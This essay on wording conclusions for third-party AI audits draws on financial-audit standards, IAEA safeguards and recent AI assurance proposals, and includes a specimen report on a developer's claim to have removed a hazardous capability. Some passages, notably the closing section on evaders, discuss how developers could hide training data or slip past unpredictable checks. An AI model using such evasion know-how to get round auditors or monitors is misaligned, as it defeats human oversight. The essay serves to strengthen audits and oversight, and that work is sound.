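An audit usually ends in an unqualified opinion, also called unmodified or clean, in which the auditor says the accounts are fairly presented. The IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* sets out when the auditor must modify that opinion. The type of modification depends on whether the auditor found a serious error or couldn't rule one out, and on whether the problem is pervasive. A problem is pervasive if it spreads beyond particular items, could affect a substantial part of the accounts, or is fundamental to understanding them.

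| | Serious but confined | Serious and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor endorses the accounts "except for" a stated matter or, if evidence was missing, "except for the possible effects" of that matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor says the accounts are not fairly presented. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion and explains why it couldn't get the evidence. It must write that it "was engaged to audit" the accounts, because it can't claim to have audited them.

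Under these rules, doubt about whether the fictional developer's list of documents is complete would be pervasive, because one omitted folder could contain all the hazardous text that matters. An auditor without good evidence that the list is complete would have to disclaim an opinion on the training data, even if every listed document were clean. A missing result from an old proxy test would be a confined problem if the auditor had rerun the test itself.

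The IAASB does not let an auditor disclaim an opinion on the accounts as a whole and then give a clean opinion on a single item in the same report, because the two would contradict each other. An AI auditor that copied this rule could not report good results from its own tests of the model alongside its doubts about the training data. But the IAASB does allow separate opinions on parts of the accounts that can be judged separately. A newly appointed auditor who couldn't check a company's opening stock may disclaim an opinion on the year's profit, which depends on that stock, and still give a clean opinion on the year-end balance sheet. What a developer trained its model on and what the finished model can do are separable in much the same way.

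### How much work lies behind the sentence

The IAASB has another standard, ISAE 3000, for assurance on subjects other than past accounts, such as a company's emissions. It distinguishes reasonable assurance from limited assurance, which takes less work and gives the reader substantially less confidence. An auditor giving reasonable assurance states its opinion that the company's statement is right in all important respects, while one giving limited assurance says only that nothing has come to its attention to make it believe the statement is seriously wrong.

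The negative wording is honest, but it tells a reader little unless the auditor also says how hard it looked. Suppose the auditor reads 1,000 documents, drawn at random from the 396 million that the developer retained, and finds nothing hazardous. It can truthfully write that nothing came to its attention. By the rule of three, the number of hazardous documents could still be as high as

$$396{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{3}{1{,}000} \approx 1.2 \text{ million},$$

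which is 300 times what the developer's claim allows. An auditor that read 300,000 documents could write the same sentence, and its evidence would bring the limit down to about 4,000.

Under a third standard, ISRS 4400, the auditor agrees a set of procedures with the client, carries them out and reports the findings without giving a conclusion. For the fictional developer, the auditor might report that it planted 300 documents and that the filter rejected all of them. This avoids overstatement because readers have to draw their own conclusions. However, the auditor doesn't vouch for the choice of procedures, so a developer could agree only to those it expected to go well. Reports of agreed-upon procedures suit expert readers, such as a regulator that specified the tests itself. A member of the public who read about 300 rejected documents could easily take it as proof that the training data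 was clean.

### All, declared or selected

The IAEA's yearly statement on nuclear safeguards uses the word "declared" to mark a more limited conclusion. For 75 states in 2024, the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". These states had accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and the agency had finished evaluating whether they had undeclared material. The agency could conclude only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities for 61 other states that had accepted the protocol but were still being evaluated, and for 31 states that had a full safeguards agreement but no protocol.

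The conclusion for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which let inspectors into only some of their facilities, covered "nuclear material in selected facilities". The IAEA drew no conclusion for another 15 states. They had an old version of a simplified agreement meant for states with little or no nuclear material, and the IAEA considers that version's terms too restrictive to support a credible conclusion.

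An auditor of a removal claim could distinguish between all the training documents, the listed ones and the ones the developer selected. The auditor can test the claim "Fewer than 1 in 100,000 listed documents are hazardous" by sampling. Without the word "listed", the claim would go beyond what the auditor had tested.

The agency can also limit its conclusion to some of a state's sites. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer reach the damaged facilities. According to *مصير مجهول لليوريانيوم*, a report on the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad, the agency concluded that declared material at the undamaged sites was still in peaceful use, but drew no conclusion about the sites that had been attacked.

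The IAEA's Director General used similar wording for Iran as a whole. He said that the agency could give no assurance about the peaceful purpose of the country's nuclear work until Iran helped resolve the open questions. This tells readers both that the assurance is missing and what Iran would have to do to get it.

### Proposals for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues want every audit of a leading AI company to state one of four AI Assurance Levels. The levels differ in how much access the auditor has and how long the audit lasts, but the most useful difference for a reader is what the auditor still assumes.

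| Level | What the auditor still assumes | Example of a conclusion, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | The company's statements are largely true | In three weeks of testing online, the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new cyberattacks |
| 2, moderate | The areas it sampled are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving it | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules |
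| 3, high | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Computing records show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| 4, very high | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Hardware and cryptographic records confirm compliance, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

The example for level 1 is a limited-assurance sentence that includes the duration and type of access, which a reader needs to interpret it. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit at this level costs $300,000–$600,000. Their estimates are about $1 million or more for level 2 and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

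At level 2, an auditor should be able to detect when a developer shows only its favourable test results, but can still miss undisclosed training runs. The audit of the fictional developer would be at about this level, because the auditor samples the training data and tests the model extensively but can't rule out deception. A reader who knows the scheme can infer from "level 2" that the completeness of the training data is still partly taken on trust. Most readers won't know the scheme, so the auditor should state this in the report.

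Brundage and colleagues would require the auditor to say which risks and kinds of information it excluded and why, including any access the company refused. The auditor would also have to explain its reasoning in enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the main steps. The conclusion should apply only under stated conditions, such as the model version and its safety settings, and should lapse when the company changes something important.

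According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires evaluators to disclose who they are, the scope of their work, limits on their access, constraints on publication and potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. A reader can tell from these disclosures how far the developer was able to shape the evidence and the published text, but not whether it did so.

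Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in 2025 as a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A report that follows it should describe how the testers built and scored the test, which model version they used and how it relates to the released one, how they tried to elicit the model's abilities, and how uncertain the results are. These details would expose several problems that can make a low score misleading, including weak elicitation and differences between the tested and released versions. But STREAM covers only tests of the model, so a developer could follow it closely and disclose nothing about the training data.

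Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a weakest-link grade for audits of AI agents. Besides grading the evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it, they grade the auditor's independence on two further scales:

- The scale for who controls the auditor runs from 0 for self-review to 3 for an auditor that a third party appoints and pays. An outside firm paid by the audited company gets 2.
- The scale for technical independence is lower if the auditor and the audited system share a model family, software tools or safeguards, because they are then likely to miss the same faults. An auditor that searched the fictional developer's corpus with the developer's own classifier would do badly here.

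The overall grade is the lowest of the grades for the three kinds of independence. A regulator's auditor that uses the audited company's model and accepts the system's own account of its behaviour gets 0, despite its excellent mandate. They reason that someone who wants an undeserved good opinion needs to defeat only one kind of independence.

The auditor reports all three grades next to the overall one, along with the share of important records that carry a declaration of scope. If an auditor has measured how many faults it can catch, Ghanem and Al-Bander require it to report its false alarm rate too, since an auditor that flagged everything would catch every fault. A named person with the authority to withhold the opinion must sign it.

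Neither Brundage and colleagues nor Ghanem and Al-Bander ask the auditor to explain how the conclusion would change if any given unverified statement were false. When the claim is that a capability was removed, that explanation may be the most useful thing a reader could learn.

### A specimen report

Suppose the fictional developer sealed its list of 396 million retained documents before training. Suppose it also gave the auditor all ten checkpoints it had listed, and allowed the auditor to train them further, take samples, and inspect records. The core of the auditor's report could then be a table with one row for each assertion.

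| Assertion | Who chose the evidence | Test | Finding | Accepted unverified | If that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 listed documents are hazardous | Auditor, at random from the sealed list | Experts read 310,000 documents, with 100 known hazardous ones mixed in | They found all 100 and no others | Documents that the filter missed are as easy to recognise as the 100 | The true share may be above the limit |
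| The developer trained the model on the listed text | Auditor, at random from the list and the ten checkpoints | Looked for signs of memorisation; repeated two stretches of training | Both matched the records | Nobody made small additions | The conclusion about the data fails |
| No later stage brought the knowledge back | Auditor, from stages in the developer's log | Sampled each stage's text; tested checkpoints before and after it | No hazardous text and no clear rise in scores | The log includes every stage | The conclusion about the data fails |
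| The list is complete | Auditor, from records the developer supplied | Traced 60 deliveries from data suppliers to the list | All 60 were on it | No text arrived by another route; the head of data signed a statement to this effect | The conclusion about the data fails |
| The model lacks the capability | Auditor, with its own questions and training text | Ran the proxy test on all ten checkpoints; fine-tuned the final one | Scores of 22–28%; it needed 93% as much training as a comparison model | The comparison model never had the capability | The model may retain more than the 93% suggests |
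| The final checkpoint is the product | Auditor | Sent the same 2,000 harmless questions to both | The answers matched | The product has no small differences | The test results apply only to the checkpoint |
| The developer disclosed all its test results | Developer | Compared 14 disclosed results with its test log | All 14 matched, and the log had no others | The developer ran no tests outside the log | Little changes, because the auditor ran its own tests |
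| Nobody is using an unfiltered copy | Developer | Read 90 days of access logs for the one copy it declared | Five people had used it, all for comparisons | No other copy exists | The conclusion about the product stands, but the hazard exists elsewhere in the company |

The sample size of 310,000 allows for the chance that the experts overlook some hazardous documents. Ten checkpoints guessing on a 535-question test would typically score between 22% and 28%.

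METR's published table of assumptions for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covers some of the same ground, but it has no column like the last one here. That column shows that three of the findings about the data depend on nearly the same unverified fact, that no other text went into training. A reader who counted the good results might think they independently supported one another. The findings about the model itself don't depend on that fact, so they would still hold if someone later found a missing folder of training text.

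The table also distinguishes between choosing an item and supplying the records it was chosen from. For instance, the auditor picked the 60 deliveries, but the developer provided the supplier records. Describing those deliveries as "selected by the auditor" would be accurate but would make the test seem stronger than it was.

Before the table, the auditor should list the important facts that don't belong to any one assertion: the dates, the model version, who paid, who could change the text before publication, and what the auditor asked for but didn't get. In this example, the auditor might have asked to search the data team's emails for mentions of other folders, and the developer might have refused because the emails contained personal information. The auditor should also say when the conclusion expires. A sensible rule would be that it expires if the developer trains the model further.

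### Three versions of the headline

The strongest headline the auditor could write would be something like this:

> In our opinion, fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the documents used to train the released model are hazardous, and the model lacks the capability. We did not rely on any statement by the developer that we could not test.

To justify this headline, the auditor would need attested records of all training, its own comparison model and a serious attempt at fine-tuning. Nobody has published such training records for a large commercial model, so an auditor should not use the headline for now. If the developer has released the weights, the auditor can already report something narrower without relying on the developer, such as how the model responded to a stated amount of fine-tuning.

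The evidence in the specimen supports a conditional version:

> If the developer's list is complete, fewer than 1 in 100,000 of its training documents are hazardous. We could not confirm that the list is complete. Separately, the model needed almost as much training to learn the subject as a comparison model that we believe never had the capability.

An auditor could abuse this form by writing "If what the developer told us is true, its claim is true," which is always correct and adds nothing. To prevent this, the condition should be one specific fact that could turn out to be false, and the auditor should have tested it as far as it reasonably could. A good check is to cross out everything that depends on the condition. In the specimen, the fine-tuning result remains. If nothing remains, the auditor should withhold its conclusion.

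The conditional form also makes weakest-link grading fairer. On the evidence scale that Ghanem and Al-Bander use, a signed statement would get 0, because the signer could have made it up. A strong conclusion that relied on the statement would also get 0, even if experts had read 310,000 documents. In the conditional version, the auditor no longer uses the statement as support, so it can grade the evidence for the rest of the sentence separately and leave the reader to decide whether to believe the developer about the list.

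The third version applies if the developer shows only one of its ten results:

> We express no conclusion on whether the developer removed the capability. The developer had ten checkpoints, showed us the test result for one, and did not let us test the others.

The auditor should withhold its conclusion only when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. If the model regained the capability after 1% of the training that a comparison model needed, the auditor should write an adverse conclusion, because that is strong evidence against the developer's claim. The IAASB guards against hiding bad news in a disclaimer by requiring even an auditor that gives no opinion to describe any other problem it knows about that would have ruled out a clean opinion.

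### Caveats that nobody reads

Careful wording achieves little if people read only a headline or the developer's press release. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, a Gulf News article by Rasheed, appeared under a headline saying that the country had secured the agency's "highest nuclear safeguards assurance". Readers of that headline would learn that the result was good, but not what the agency had concluded.

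More specialised readers do seem to notice the difference. In a 2026 statement to the agency's board, the EU distinguished the 75 states with the broader conclusion from 63 whose evaluation was still under way. It could do so easily because the agency uses the same few conclusions every year and counts the states in each group.

If an auditor puts the condition in the same sentence as the conclusion, anyone who quotes that sentence has to repeat the condition or visibly cut it. A warning on page 40 is much easier to ignore. The IAASB also requires the section heading to state the type of opinion, so even someone who reads only the headings of an audit report will see "Disclaimer of Opinion".

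Developers will still want to summarise the report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the developer publish a summary and the auditor confirm that it is fair. The auditor could also require, by contract, that the developer quote the headline in full whenever it mentions the audit. This would stop the developer from writing only "independently audited" in an advertisement, but it wouldn't bind journalists or competitors.

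### Disclaimers as a shield

An auditor can avoid ever being wrong by listing enough limitations. It might skip a difficult test, list what the test would have checked as unverified, and still collect its fee.

Financial auditors can't do this so easily. If management restricts the audit after it has begun, the IAASB requires the auditor to ask management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor normally has to tell the people who oversee the company, such as its board, and look for the evidence elsewhere. Being unable to do a particular test doesn't count as a limitation if another test can provide the evidence. If the possible effects of the missing evidence are serious and pervasive, the auditor has to withdraw from the audit, or disclaim an opinion if withdrawal isn't practicable or possible.

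An AI auditor should give a reason for every item it left unverified, because "no test exists", "the developer refused" and "we ran out of time" each point to somebody different who could do better next time. Brundage and colleagues say that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, with a fair process to settle disagreements. This seems right when a developer refuses to provide a list of checkpoints, but it would be unfair when the developer withholds a log of hazardous text that it has offered to show to cleared experts on site.

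Auditors also need some protection. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors typically have much less money than AI developers, and that the fear of a lawsuit could make them avoid the riskiest systems. Clear statements about what they didn't check help auditors take on this work, but those statements shouldn't protect an auditor that accepted a claim it could easily have tested.

Withholding a conclusion can also put pressure on the inspected party. In 2024, the IAEA gave no conclusion for 15 states with the old simplified agreement and offered to help them amend or cancel it. Four more states changed their agreements in 2025, and the number without a conclusion fell to 11, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. The figures don't show why those states acted, and the agency had wanted the change since 2005, so any pressure worked slowly.

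### What a single grade hides

Buyers and regulators like grades because they can set a minimum. Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest at least 2 on all three of their scales for high-risk systems. But audits with the same overall grade can differ greatly, as their own calculations show. They estimate how often an audit would find and report a fault that the audited system had missed, averaged over four kinds of fault:

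| Audit | Control of the auditor | Technical independence | Evidence | Overall grade | Faults found and reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's internal team, same model family | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.0% |
| Outside firm, same model family | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 29.2% |
| Internal team, independent technology, attested records | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 55.8% |

The outside firm would find nearly ten times as many faults as the internal team in the first row, but both get 0. These percentages come from a model whose inputs Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, so they illustrate the problem and don't measure any real audit.

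The lowest grade may not mark the weakest part of an audit, because a 1 on one scale needn't be worse than a 2 on another. In one of their examples, the auditor gets 1 for who controls it and 2 for technical independence. But in their model, the auditor has a 60% chance of reporting a fault it has found and only a 50.9% chance of finding it in the first place. Splitting one grade on a single scale into two would also change some overall grades, even if the audits stayed the same.

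Publishing the three separate grades solves part of this problem. The auditor of a removal claim should also grade each conclusion separately, because the evidence about the finished model may be much better than the evidence about the data. Averaging the grades would be worse than using the lowest one, because a large number of tests could then make up for a missing list. If a regulator needs a single threshold, it can apply one to the conclusion it cares about.

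### Telling evaders where to look

A candid report could help dishonest developers and people with bad intentions. If the auditor says it didn't check one storage system, a dishonest developer knows where to hide text next time. If the auditor describes the kinds of hazardous document the filter tends to miss, someone with bad intentions could learn what hazardous information the model is most likely to know.

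The developer usually knows what its auditor looked at, because it provided the access, so keeping the gaps from the public does little to stop that developer from exploiting them. Unpredictable checks work better. Suppose the fictional developer has ten storage systems and the auditor can examine only three of them at each audit. If it always examines the same three, text hidden in another is safe. If it chooses three at random each time, text that stays in one place has a 30% chance of coming to light at each audit, and over three audits the chance is

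$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%.$$

The auditor can publish this method in full without helping anyone, as long as nobody can predict the draw.

Hazardous details should be kept out of the public report. Readers need to know that the auditor left some kinds of text untested and how much that could affect the conclusion, but they seldom need to know which kinds. The auditor could write that it tested the filter on three of eight kinds of document and name the other five in a confidential annex. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, and giving the public a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions.

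The public version should disclose that a gap exists, even if the details stay confidential. If the auditor left out the five untested kinds of text altogether, readers would rely on the filter for text nobody had tested it on. The omission wouldn't hinder an evader who already knew about the gap.
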